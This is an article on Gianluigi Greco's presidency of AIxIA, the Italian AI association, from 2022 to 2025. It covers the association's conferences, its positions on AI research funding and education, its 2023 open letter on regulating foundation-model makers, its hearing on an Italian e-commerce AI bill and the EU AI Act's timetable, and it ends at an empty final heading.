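# Gianluigi Greco's presidency of AIxIA, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (2022–2025)

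## Greco, the association and its work from 2022 to 2025

Gianluigi Greco was president of AIxIA, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, from January 2022 to the end of 2025. AIxIA is the scientific society for Italy's artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Greco is a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, in southern Italy. He succeeded Piero Poccianti, who had worked in computing at the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. Andrea Orlandini, a robotics researcher, succeeded Greco in January 2026.

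The European Union adopted its AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, in 2024, and Italy passed a national law on AI in September 2025. Greco took on a public role outside the association during his presidency. AgID (2023), the Agency for Digital Italy, introduced him as president of AIxIA and coordinator of the thirteen experts who were to write the national AI strategy. Most of the association's own work was more routine, and much of it had begun before his presidency.

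### What AIxIA is

Researchers and university professors founded AIxIA in 1988 as a non-profit society. In a press release, AIxIA (2026) described its purpose as to promote AI research and teaching in Italy, spread knowledge of the subject, and give universities, research centres and firms a place to meet. Members elect a governing board (the *consiglio direttivo*) and a board of auditors. The governing board then chooses the president and the other officers, so a presidency does not begin on the date of the members' vote.

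Estimates of the membership differ. In *About us*, on its English website, AIxIA claims over 1,000 members, but the list of past conferences there stops at 2018, so the text is several years old. Prima Pagina News' *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale. I rettori italiani scelgono Gianluigi Greco*, a news agency report of 28 November 2025, put the figure at more than 1,500 professors and researchers in universities and in public and private research centres. Nearly the same sentence appears in Greco's speaker biographies, so the agency probably took the figure from there rather than counting members itself. The association may well have grown, but without a date for either figure, it is impossible to tell how much of the growth happened during Greco's four years as president.

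Working groups do much of the association's scientific work. The older text on the English website lists eight, covering argumentation, robotics, natural language processing, machine learning, multi-agent systems, knowledge representation and reasoning, AI for ageing, and AI for cultural heritage. AIxIA now lists twelve, with new groups on cybersecurity, healthcare, business process management, and economic paradigms and strategic reasoning. The current list does not include the new groups' starting dates, and some may date from Poccianti's presidency.

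The association also has an international journal, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, which IOS Press publishes. In the *Call for Papers* for the 2022 AIxIA conference, the organisers promised to invite longer versions of selected papers for submission to the journal.

AIxIA's main link abroad is its membership in the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), which dates from 1982. EurAI gives a prize for the best European doctoral thesis on AI, appoints fellows for exceptional research, and organizes the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) with its member societies. Individual AIxIA members get modest benefits, including cheaper registration at ECAI and at EurAI's summer school, and electronic access to EurAI's official journal.

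### Greco's career

According to AIxIA's profile *Gianluigi Greco*, which predates his time as rector, he researches automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from formally stated knowledge; multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs must coordinate or cooperate; and algorithms that respect principles of fairness when an AI system helps make decisions. CRUI, the conference of Italian university rectors, records in its biography of him that he won a best paper award in 2008 for a study of how intelligent agents interact, and another in 2018, from the international conference IJCAI, for a study of how opinions spread on social media. AIxIA gave him its Marco Somalvico Award for young researchers in 2009, and EurAI made him a fellow in 2020. He has been a full professor at Calabria since November 2017, Prima Pagina News reported, and from 2018 he directed the university's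 Department of Mathematics and Computer Science. He also coordinated projects with industrial partners and helped launch several start-ups, which is relevant to a society that wants firms as well as academics at its meetings.

### The elections of 2021 and 2025

AIxIA's members voted for a new governing board and new auditors on 15 December 2021. The association announced Greco's appointment as president on 19 January 2022 in *Board Elections and New Appointments* (2022). Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini became vice-presidents, Gabriella Cortellessa secretary and Stefano Ferilli treasurer. The association also thanked Poccianti and the outgoing board for their work from 2018 to 2021. Poccianti had become president in 2017, and he was a member of the governing board in early 2025.

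The announcement contained names, thanks and good wishes, but no programme. Soon after, on 8 February 2022, AIxIA added to its press list an interview with Greco as new president by the website Notizie.ai. A second interview, with the news agency Adnkronos, followed on 4 March and was about the war in Ukraine and weapons that use AI. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion eight days before, which seems to have determined the topic.

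Four years later the association followed the same procedure. At the general assembly of 13 November 2025, eighteen candidates came forward for the governing board and three for the board of auditors. Members whose fees were up to date could vote online on 26 and 27 November. AIxIA's *Rinnovo cariche sociali* (2025) also listed Matteo Baldoni as chair of the committee in charge of the vote, with Francesca Fracasso and Luca Sambucci as the other members. The new governing board took office on 1 January 2026. At its first meeting it elected Orlandini, a senior researcher at the National Research Council (CNR), and AIxIA announced the result on 13 January.

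Orlandini had been a member of AIxIA since 2005 and had held senior posts at two of the annual conferences under Greco. *Audizione AIxIA sulla Proposta di Legge Nr. 1940* (Greco, Orlandini and Poccianti, 2025), the association's written evidence to the Chamber of Deputies in February 2025, lists him on its title page as coordinator of the association's scientific board. Two of the five officers of 2022 hold the same posts in 2026, Ghidini as vice-president and Cortellessa as secretary. Aniello Murano, of the University of Naples Federico II, is the other vice-president, and Roberto Micalizio, of the University of Turin, is the treasurer. Poccianti, Greco's predecessor as president, still sits with them on the presidential council.

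Greco, meanwhile, had become rector of his university. The Università della Calabria's (2025) election call, signed on 9 June, set the first ballot for 30 September 2025, for a six-year term from 2025 to 2031. The outgoing rector's mandate ran to 31 October, so Greco's term would have started at the beginning of November. This fits with Il Quotidiano del Sud's *UNICAL VOICE* (2026), which covered his review of his first year on 30 October 2026. In late November 2025, Prima Pagina News described him as rector "since last month", perhaps counting from the election. Within weeks, the president of the rectors' conference had also put him in charge of its group on digital strategies.

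He led both the university and the association for about two months. The previous AIxIA board had served from 2018 to 2021 and his served from 2022 to 2025, so his term ended when it was due to end. AIxIA has not given his new job as a reason for his departure.

Several web pages do not reflect these changes. AIxIA's English history page still lists Poccianti as "in office" and omits Greco from the list of presidents. SFSCON's *Gianluigi Greco*, a speaker biography from a free-software conference, still presents Greco as the current president. EUPeace's *Gianluigi Greco is the new Rector of the University of Calabria*, a notice from an alliance of European universities, does the same. It was probably correct when it appeared but became wrong at the end of 2025. The rectors' conference gives the correct dates, 2022 to 2025.

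### The annual conferences

When Greco became president, AIxIA had held its national conference every year since 2015 and less often before that. The first conference of his presidency, the twenty-first in the series, took place in Udine, in north-eastern Italy, from 28 November to 2 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the third day. *AIxIA 2022*, the proceedings edited by Dovier, Montanari and Orlandini, contains 33 full papers and one invited paper. The organisers added specialised workshops to the main programme because, according to AIxIA (2022), the field's growth had left particular communities in need of a place to meet.

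At least two of those workshops were new. One covered AI in healthcare, and its organisers numbered it as the first in AIxIA's *Program and Accepted Papers*. The other, AIxPA, covered AI in public administration and was also numbered as the first. These are among the few activities that certainly began while Greco was president. The healthcare workshop had a second edition in 2023, and later merged with a workshop on combining deductive and inductive reasoning for a two-day meeting at the European AI conference, ECAI 2025.

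The 2023 conference took place at Roma Tre University from 6 to 9 November, as part of the centenary of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). In its advance notice, *22nd International Conference Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the CNR expected more than 350 researchers from universities and research centres around the world. The invited speakers included Luigia Carlucci Aiello, emeritus professor at Sapienza University and a former president of AIxIA, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. AIxIA's working groups promoted many of the thematic workshops.

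The most visible attempt in these years to reach people outside research was also in Rome. On the first morning, the organisers held a public event at the Teatro Palladium called "Intelligenza Artificiale: istruzioni per l'uso" (artificial intelligence, instructions for use), about the effect of AI on schools and younger generations. A separate event brought in companies that work with AI.

The 2024 conference moved to Bolzano, from 25 to 28 November. According to AIxIA's *Preface* to the proceedings, authors submitted 41 regular papers. At least three members of the programme committee reviewed each one, and the committee accepted 24, or 59%. It also accepted 15 of 21 "discussion papers", a category for position papers and short versions of work that had recently appeared elsewhere. Two of the three keynote lectures were about planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence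 of actions to reach a goal, and the third was about language. The conference also included 22 workshops, a meeting for doctoral students and a public panel on generative AI and large language models.

Twenty-four papers is fewer than Udine's 33, and an acceptance rate of 59% is high for a research conference, but neither figure is much of a criticism given the event's purpose. AIxIA's *23rd International Conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a meeting for members and others, where people present significant work but "above all" exchange ideas across disciplines. Much of that exchange must have happened in the 22 workshops held alongside the main track.

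The host universities and a few officers who were involved year after year did most of the organising for the conferences. Orlandini was a programme chair in Udine and general chair in Rome, where the programme chairs came from the city's three large public universities, one from each. AIxIA credited the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano with organising the 2024 conference, and Cortellessa, AIxIA's secretary, signed the preface with Alessandro Artale and Marco Montali. They thanked the governing board for its "steadfast assistance". Greco led that board, so he had some part in the result, but he was not one of the editors in Udine, the chairs in Rome or the signatories in Bolzano.

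### The European conference in Bologna

ECAI, the European AI conference, took place in Italy in 2025. AIxIA had hosted it once before, in 2006 at Riva del Garda, and had dropped its own national conference that year. It seems to have done the same in 2025, since its news list for the year includes a call for prizes and the board election but no national conference.

The twenty-eighth ECAI took place in Bologna from 25 to 30 October 2025. Workshops, tutorials and events for doctoral students filled the first two days, at the university's engineering school, and the main conference took up the other four, at the city's congress centre. *Looking ahead to ECAI2025* (Smith, 2025), a preview for the news site AIhub, lists over 50 workshops, on subjects from healthcare to space, and over 20 half-day tutorials. The organisers made sustainability a theme of the conference. The main track received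 a record 3,266 abstracts, followed by 2,667 full papers, of which 23% were accepted. The conference in Bolzano a year earlier had received 41 regular papers.

AIxIA's role in ECAI 2025 is less clear than its own account suggests. In a January 2026 press release, AIxIA said that it had organised the conference and that Murano, one of its new vice-presidents, had been a chair. Before the event, APICe, a University of Bologna website, stated only that EurAI and AIxIA would "support" it. These descriptions could both be accurate if local researchers did the daily work in AIxIA's name, as they had for the Rome and Bolzano conferences. ECAI was the largest event connected with AIxIA during Greco's term, and it opened just before he became rector.

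### Schools, seminars, prizes and industry events

AIxIA ran an international summer school in 2024 for doctoral students and established researchers. It assigned the design of each of the six main sessions to one of its working groups (AIxIA, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This was a sensible use of the groups, which otherwise meet mainly at the annual conference, and the content came from specialists in each field rather than from the president's office.

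The association also runs a seminar series, the Spotlight Seminars on AI. It announced rounds in spring 2024 and winter 2025, in the second half of Greco's term, and another in spring 2026, after he had left. AIxIA does not give a founding date for the seminars or the summer school in those announcements, so it would be wrong to credit him with starting them.

AIxIA had awards and scholarships for students and young researchers long before Greco became president in 2022, and he received an award himself in 2009. The practice continued under Greco and his successor, with calls for prizes in April 2025 and April 2026. The association's website also has an education section with a map of university courses in AI.

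Greco spoke as president of AIxIA in the opening session of the 2024 AI Forum, a gathering for businesses. He discussed opportunities for Italian companies to speed up their business. According to *AI Forum 2024*, from the trade outlet LineaEDP, he appeared alongside Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's co-rapporteur for the AI Act, Mario Nobile, the director general of AgID, and Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority. On its news list, AIxIA advertised the next such forum for 15 April 2026 in Milan, by which time Orlandini was president.

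## The case for public research and wider AI education

In early 2024 the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies was examining how AI, especially generative AI, might affect the job market, and it invited AIxIA to contribute. The governing board replied in February with *Rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro*, a memorandum of a few pages. It presents the board's views and does not mention Greco by name.

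### Why the board put foundations before tools

The board began by warning against prediction. The internet and the smartphone had brought down Nokia and Kodak when both companies seemed indestructible, while the metaverse had spread far more slowly than people had expected a few years before. Research on AI and employment since 2013 has also been inconclusive. Researchers agree that machines will take over a great many tasks, but some forecast heavy job losses and others a period of adjustment followed by higher productivity and better conditions for everyone. The board did not choose between these forecasts, although it had leaned towards the pessimists earlier in the memorandum. There it cited several studies' forecasts of an overall loss of jobs, then added that AI would also create new occupations.

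The board was more certain about who is at risk. Earlier upheavals at work mostly hit people with little schooling, but AI competes with office workers and even programmers, whose jobs had looked safe until recently. The board did not spell out what this means for education. More years of school would be an obvious remedy if AI threatened only low-skilled jobs, but since it threatens graduates too, the issue becomes what they are taught.

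The board also argued that employers' requirements can change faster than a student can finish secondary school or a degree, so a course built around today's software may be out of date before the class graduates. It therefore asked for solid foundations in computing and AI, which would let workers understand the technology and "learn to learn" new tools, and for continuous training on the job. It wanted this training to reach doctors, economists and people who work in the courts as well as engineers. The board offered no evidence that foundations serve workers better than practice with particular tools. The view is reasonable, but a society of computer scientists could be expected to hold it.

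The board also worried that commercial pressure was pushing immature tools onto the market. It thought the excitement about ChatGPT went well beyond what such systems could do. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The board also reminded the deputies that other kinds of AI, besides generative AI, were about to enter workplaces.

### Three proposals to the deputies

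The first proposal was to link research to schooling, so that new results reach secondary schools and universities, and students learn how AI works as well as how to use it. The board offered to help legislators find suitable measures but did not name any.

The second was a competence centre for "fair and safe" AI, with branches across the country. It would help small firms, craftspeople and their trade associations understand the technology, find suppliers and plan how to use it. Italy already had something similar. According to AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, the national strategy written by the committee that Greco coordinated, the government had set up eight national competence centres under its 2018 industrial plan and was also financing 40 European digital innovation hubs. The board did not explain how its centre would fit in with them. The strategy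 came closer to explaining this by proposing a network of local "facilitators", each responsible for one or more industries, who would assess what firms need and bring them together with Italian software companies. This closely resembles the board's idea, and Greco contributed to both, but the strategy does not credit the memorandum.

The third proposal is by far the most detailed. The board wanted legislators to use a public European database of online job advertisements, which the University of Milano-Bicocca coordinates with funding from the EU agency Cedefop and from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The system collects about 50 million advertisements a year, in 28 languages, from more than 500 websites. It classifies each by occupation and extracts the skills the employer wants. For Italy it covers about 3.5 million distinct advertisements, in enough detail to compare regions or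 municipalities. The series started in 2019, and researchers had already used it to study the effects of Covid and the demand for AI skills in Italy.

Such data would show a change in demand almost as soon as firms begin to recruit for it, which is an advantage when forecasts are as poor as the board said. They are less useful for tracking job losses, the committee's other concern, because advertisements show only the posts that employers want to fill. Small firms also often hire without advertising. The board thanked Fabio Mercorio, of Milano-Bicocca, for his comments on the draft, which may explain why this part is so thorough.

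### Public research and the innovation fund

In the memorandum's short case for public research, the board wanted the state to strengthen both basic and applied AI research so that Italy could develop the technology freely, with less risk of a "digital oligarchy" of big companies, naming Google, Amazon and Meta. The reasoning seems to be that a country without its own expertise has to accept whatever those companies sell, on their terms.

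Greco's committee developed the same idea in the national strategy. It warned that a country that only uses AI built elsewhere becomes strategically dependent, and that imported systems carry the ideas and values of the societies that made them. The main difficulty, it conceded, was that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt for many products, increasingly come from private laboratories whose spending Italy often cannot match. Public research could not remove the dependence at that level, so the committee proposed the narrower goal of building Italian and multilingual models for particular fields, such as health and public administration. Researchers built Minerva, a language model trained from the start for Italian, and presented work on it at a national research conference in December 2025.

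The board asked for stronger research without saying what it should cost. A year later, Greco gave evidence on Bill 1940, which dealt with AI in electronic commerce. Article 7 provided for a fund for innovation and technological development. Greco and colleagues welcomed the money for training and innovation. They asked for the university ministry to be involved too, to bring in basic research, which they saw as the stimulus for later transfer to industry. They also wanted the government's digital transformation department to help spread simple and inclusive digital services. They did not comment on the size of the fund or propose a share for research.

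### Counting the courses

On education, the board cited a census of university courses that AIxIA had conducted with the AI laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computing research. According to the board, the census showed that many departments, not only scientific and technical ones, were taking up AI, but that their efforts needed support and better organisation.

The national strategy reports over 160 curricula in 53 universities for 2023. The board called the exercise a census of AI degrees, but the strategy describes curricula that include some teaching connected with AI. That is a much looser test, which an economics degree with one relevant module might meet.

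*Teaching Artificial Intelligence in Italian Universities*, an undated survey by Cadoli and Carizzi made for the association well before Greco's presidency, found AI courses in 45 curricula. Of those courses, 42 were purely about AI and 31 had some AI content, and 58 teachers were involved. The number of curricula has more than tripled since then, although the two counts may have used different definitions. AIxIA does not seem to have published a newer total alongside its map of courses.

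The number of courses had grown, but Italy still had too few graduates. Greco's committee reported that the country had the EU's lowest share of graduates in information and communication technology, at 1.5%, and ranked fourth from last for basic digital skills, which fewer than 46% of citizens had. The national doctorate in AI, which started in 2020/21 and brings together 61 universities and research bodies, was enrolling about 150 students a year.

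The committee's remedies went further than the memorandum. In schools, it wanted to train teachers first and then pupils, using the part of civic education that already covers digital citizenship. In universities, it wanted every degree to include the basics of AI, adapted to each subject, including those outside science and technology. Part of universities' performance-related funding could depend on the proportion of their degrees that offered this teaching.

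Greco has continued to speak about education since leaving AIxIA. At the education fair Didacta, he presented training as a strategic way to drive innovation, not just an emergency response to new technology. In October 2026, Zazoom's *Greco Crui* (2026) reported his remarks that students and teachers should make the best use of AI for learning. Google for Education was one of the promoters of the event where he spoke. The memorandum never asked universities to avoid commercial tools, so this does not contradict it, but it suggests how hard it is for universities to do without the companies that the board had warned about.

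### A shortage of research money or of adoption?

An obvious objection to the association's case for more public research is that Italy already produces plenty of research but its firms make little use of it, so more money for laboratories would not solve the problem. Some of the best evidence for this objection is in the strategy that Greco's committee wrote. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, although far behind China, India and the United States, and Italian groups took part in 12% of European AI projects. Yet only 15% of small and medium-sized enterprises had begun a pilot project with AI in 2022, up nine percentage points in a year. The committee also ranked Italy last in Europe for AI start-ups.

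Both main figures have weaknesses. A count of publications favours large countries and does not measure quality. The SME figure is for a year in which ChatGPT was available for only the last month, so it is a poor guide to adoption in 2026. The start-up data are also confusing. The committee gave a total of just over 350 founded since 2017, but elsewhere gave a rate of 0.68 per million inhabitants, compared with about two in France and Germany. A total of 350 would mean about six per million, so the two figures must use different definitions.

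Later evidence also casts doubt on the idea that Italian firms are not interested. A wire report in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione* on 28 September 2026 covered an analysis of the national competence centres, which had used recovery-plan money to help firms adopt new technology. The centres offered €114 million in calls for projects, and firms requested more than €211 million. The analysts concluded that capacity to respond, rather than demand, would be the limit in future. Subsidised projects are naturally popular, and these also covered robotics, cybersecurity and 3D printing, so the figures do not measure demand for AI alone. Still, they support the board's second proposal better than anything in the memorandum.

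Paolo Traverso, director of strategic planning at the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, thinks the obstacle comes later. "Italy is full of pilot projects," he said in December 2025, adding that it lacked the will to move beyond them. He had in mind work such as a system for the province of Trento that predicts tourist flows and recommends how local operators should respond, for instance by adding parking. If he is right, the share of SMEs with a pilot is not a very good measure of success.

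The government has taken up the same problem. In June 2026 the industry and university ministers signed a strategic plan for 2026–2028 and created a permanent joint committee to coordinate their policies. Their ministries described the difficulty of turning research into industrial applications as one of the main structural problems of the Italian system, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione* of 24 June.

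Research and education still mattered when Greco's committee wrote the strategy, even though adoption was probably the larger gap. The committee blamed the slow spread of AI largely on a lack of skilled people, and most of those people train in universities and research projects. The association's strongest argument is therefore about staff and students. Its argument about independence from big companies is weaker, since Italy cannot match their spending.

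### FAIR after the recovery plan

Much of the recent growth in Italian AI research depended on temporary money. Italy's recovery plan, which the EU financed after the pandemic, funded FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a partnership of universities, research centres and firms. ResearchItaly's *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership*, a notice on the university ministry's website, put the grant at over €114 million, for 350 scientists from 25 partners. Marco Conti, who chaired FAIR's scientific and technical committee, said one aim was to train new talent and keep it in Italy. FAIR started in 2023, so it cannot explain Italy's seventh place for publications in 2022.

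Greco's committee warned in 2024 that ordinary funding would probably not sustain the many additional AI researchers paid for with recovery-plan money, and that the people who had just been trained would leave. It called for an exceptional hiring plan in universities, research bodies and firms. By comparison, it said, Germany had earmarked €500 million in 2024 alone for 150 new professorships in AI, more than four times FAIR's whole grant. The committee gave no equivalent sum for Italy, and the German figure is uncertain because the strategy gives the same €500 million a page later for investment in foundation models.

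FAIR's partners met in Rome in December 2025 to discuss what would come after the recovery plan. *For a Human-Centered AI* (2025), an account by Fondazione Bruno Kessler, one of the partners, says the FAIR foundation will continue as a national infrastructure but mentions no new grant. The foundation's purpose allows for one, as the OECD policy database entry *Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR) Centre* (2025) describes it as carrying out the recovery-plan projects "along with future investments" in AI.

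The recovery plan expired in August 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a dedicated replacement for FAIR's money. In June it had approved a decree that placed universities, research and training at the centre of national AI strategy, according to Bosco's *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia della strategia* (2026), but a central role does not guarantee funding. The closest thing to a successor is the university ministry's new three-year research plan, which has a single fund and a fixed timetable for calls. Italpress' *Ricerca, MUR* (2026) reported in October that the plan's first calls had awarded more than €364 million to 239 projects, an average of about €1.5 million each. The plan covers research in general, so AI groups have to compete with other fields for the money.

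The minister, Anna Maria Bernini, prefers to stress what the state has already spent, which she put at €11 billion in Italpress' *Ricerca, Bernini "Investiti 11 mld, Italia riconosciuta a livello internazionale"* (2026), published on 2 December. Three weeks earlier, Zazoom's *Finito il Pnrr la ricerca italiana torna precaria* (2026), a repost from the news site Quotidiano.net, gave the recovery plan's contribution through her ministry as about €8.4 billion over four years. That money helped to hire thousands of researchers, all on temporary contracts that end in 2026. Until the end of the year, a special law allows public research bodies such as the National Research Council, which coordinates FAIR, to give temporary researchers permanent jobs, but it has never applied to universities.

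## Regulation of model makers, national AI law and a pause in development

In November 2023 AIxIA asked for binding rules on the companies that build the largest AI models. It was far more reluctant in February 2025 about a bill that would have imposed disclosure duties on firms that sell online. Another dispute began in September 2026, over whether AI companies should slow down. Greco was no longer president by then and did not speak for AIxIA.

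### The open letter of November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the EU institutions were in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act. The European Commission had drafted it in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Foundation models have no single use, so they fitted the draft badly, and the European Parliament wanted separate duties for the companies that make them.

France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in mid-November. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself. They also feared that untested rules would hold back Europe's own model makers, including a promising one in France and another in Germany. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each maker would publish a model card, a standard description of what a model can do, where it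 fails and how the maker tested it. Makers would face no penalties at first, but the governments left room to add them later if makers broke the code. They wanted the code to cover small makers too, because customers might otherwise trust small makers less.

Italian researchers answered on 26 November with an open letter to their own government, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The list of signatories began with nine scientific societies and research bodies, including AIxIA, the FAIR foundation and the committee that coordinates the national doctorate in AI. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell, who had spoken at AIxIA's conference in Rome earlier that month, signed as individuals. So did AIxIA's two vice-presidents, Bacciu and Ghidini, and its past president, Poccianti. Greco is not listed among the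 individual signatories, so the letter is evidence of the association's position under his presidency but not of his own.

The signatories' main argument was about small firms. Suppose an Italian company builds a product for hospitals on a model it buys from a large company outside Europe. The AI Act makes the Italian company responsible for the product's reliability, but the company cannot inspect the data behind the model or correct the model's errors. Without rules for the maker, the signatories wrote, the whole burden of compliance would fall on a firm with no control over the most important component. They therefore saw regulating the makers as a way to protect European industry. They considered model cards and voluntary codes inadequate because nobody can penalise a company for ignoring them. They said experience had amply shown this, but gave no examples.

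They also listed the models' faults, including secrecy about training data, unpredictable errors, usefulness for disinformation and answers that are hard to explain. They wanted "lean but certain" rules and asked the government to "continue" working towards such rules, although it had just endorsed the opposite policy.

The argument about control is strong, because a duty to test a model is of little use if it falls on someone who cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The signatories had less standing to speak for small firms. Nearly all of them were academics, with a handful of business people, such as the head of the Italian cloud provider CoreTech, and none of the nine organisations represents small businesses. The signatories also did not consider that makers might pass on the cost of compliance or delay releasing new models in Europe.

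Negotiators reached a deal less than two weeks after the letter, and the final Act is closer to the letter than to the three governments' paper. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, must keep technical documentation for regulators and explain a model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could do so. Makers of these models must test for such risks and reduce them, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

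The three governments got part of what they wanted, since a maker can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code. Under a purely voluntary system it would have had no further obligation, but the Act requires it to meet the same duties in some other way. This supports the view of voluntary codes held by the letter's signatories better than any evidence they offered in 2023. The letter probably changed little, because Parliament had been demanding binding rules since June of that year.

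### The hearing on Bill 1940

On 12 February 2025, the Chamber of Deputies' committee on productive activities heard AIxIA on Bill 1940, which concerns AI in online commerce. Greco and his two co-authors presented the positions in their written evidence as the association's.

Greco and colleagues thought the bill too narrow. They wanted one general law that would also cover research, training, the return of talented people from abroad, finance for companies and crimes committed with AI-generated content. Parliament would have to update it as the technology changed. The narrower approach has some merit, since shoppers encounter AI constantly and rarely know why a website shows them a particular product or price, and a law for one trade can be more precise. But a series of such laws would leave a company that sells both online and in other ways with several sets of rules. Parliament adopted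 a general law, Law 132/2025, that September.

They asked the deputies to keep to the EU's wording in article 2, which contained the bill's definitions. Otherwise the same program might count as AI under Italian law but not under EU law, or fall into a different category in each.

Article 6 gave supervision of AI in online commerce to AgID and ACN. Greco and colleagues approved of the two agencies but thought their remit should be wider than online commerce. ACN has expertise in cybersecurity, which they expected to become central to AI, and AgID has expertise in public administration. They suggested adding scientific committees of professors and leading researchers, which would have given people like AIxIA's members a formal role. They did not discuss independence, the most obvious weakness of the choice. Both agencies answer to the government, whereas the AI Act requires national authorities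 to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

They also wrongly told the deputies that a phase of the Act had begun on 2 February 2025 with penalties for companies whose systems broke the rules for high-risk uses. The provisions that took effect that day banned certain practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, and required organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. The high-risk rules were still eighteen months away. Greco and colleagues were right that member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and that penalties could not apply before then.

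In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models; national authorities and most penalties |
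| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot; the Commission's power to fine model makers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

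### Disclosure and discrimination

Greco and colleagues objected most strongly to article 3. As they described it, the article would have required companies to publish detailed information about their algorithms, including how they reach decisions, what data they use and how the company validated them. They supported transparency in principle but called this duty excessive. They pointed out that some AI models' decisions are hard to explain, and argued that the duty would burden SMEs most and bring users no real benefit. In their view, Italy should not add to the EU's transparency requirements, because these already vary with the level of risk and online commerce is not a critical sector.

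The last of these arguments is the strongest. Customers gain little from a page of validation results, and EU consumer law already requires sellers to tell them when software has personalised a price. The argument that some models can't be explained is weaker, because it would exempt the systems that most need scrutiny.

It also seems to contradict the open letter. In 2023 AIxIA treated the difficulty of explaining a model's answers as a reason for regulation, and in 2025 as a reason against disclosure. The two positions are compatible if what matters is who must explain. The letter was about duties for makers, who have the information, while article 3 would have put the duty on sellers, who often do not. By 2025 the AI Act had also given the signatories most of what they wanted, so opposing further national rules did not contradict the letter. But Greco and colleagues did not mention the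 letter or distinguish makers from sellers. They objected to new disclosure rules in general, including for a large retailer that builds its own system and knows exactly what is in it.

Article 5 banned discrimination and called for an ethical assessment. Greco and colleagues replied that bias in AI is a problem of society, not of computer systems. They said that engineers should study and reduce it, but that nobody can ask them to prevent discrimination that society produces and spreads. They argued that responsibility lies in how people design and use a service, not in the AI that makes it possible.

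This is partly right. A program that learns from a company's past hiring will learn the company's past preferences, and no technical repair will make the company fair. But engineers' own choices can also create bias. In an American case described by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, a program chose patients for extra medical care by predicting what they would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Unequal access to care was a social problem, but using cost to measure illness was a design decision, and the researchers greatly reduced the bias by changing it.

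The AI Act treats bias as partly technical. Under article 10, the developer of a high-risk system that learns from data must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be representative enough, given the system's purpose, of the people on whom it will be used. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information such as ethnic origin where they need it to find bias. These rules do not require a system to be free of discrimination, so they are compatible with the view that engineers should analyse and reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with the statement that bias does not concern computer systems. However, article 10 covers only high-risk systems, and most of an online shop's uses of AI are not high-risk.

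### One shop under three sets of rules

Suppose a shoe shop with four employees sells online and pays an Italian software company for a chatbot that answers customers' questions and recommends products. The software company built the chatbot on a model from a large American firm. A customer complains that the chatbot keeps steering her towards the most expensive boots.

The signatories of the 2023 letter would have started with the American firm, requiring it to test the model and explain its limits to the software company, which could then correct the chatbot or choose another model. The shop would benefit only indirectly. The letter was mostly about small firms that build products on foundation models, and offered less to those that only buy such products.

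As Greco and colleagues described it, article 3 of Bill 1940 would have required the shop to publish how the chatbot reaches its recommendations, along with the data and tests behind it. The shop has none of this information. It could ask the software company, but that company doesn't know what the American firm trained the model on either. The shop would probably publish a meaningless statement copied from the supplier or go without a chatbot. AIxIA's objection to the bill was sound in this case.

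Under the AI Act, the American firm documents the model and informs the software company, which must design the chatbot so that customers know they are talking to a machine. The shop has little to do as long as it uses the chatbot as supplied. If it commissioned its own chatbot based on the model and ran it under its own name, it could become the "provider" and take over the software company's duties. The Act does not entitle the customer to an explanation of the boots in either case.

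Her position changes if the shop lets people pay in instalments and uses AI to judge whether they can afford it, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. From December 2027 the developer of the scoring system will have to check its data for bias. The shop will have to follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and assess the effect on customers' rights before it starts using the system. If the shop refuses a customer because of the score, the customer can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons were. Neither the model's complexity nor the shop's small size excuses it from explaining.

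### Greco and the call for a slowdown

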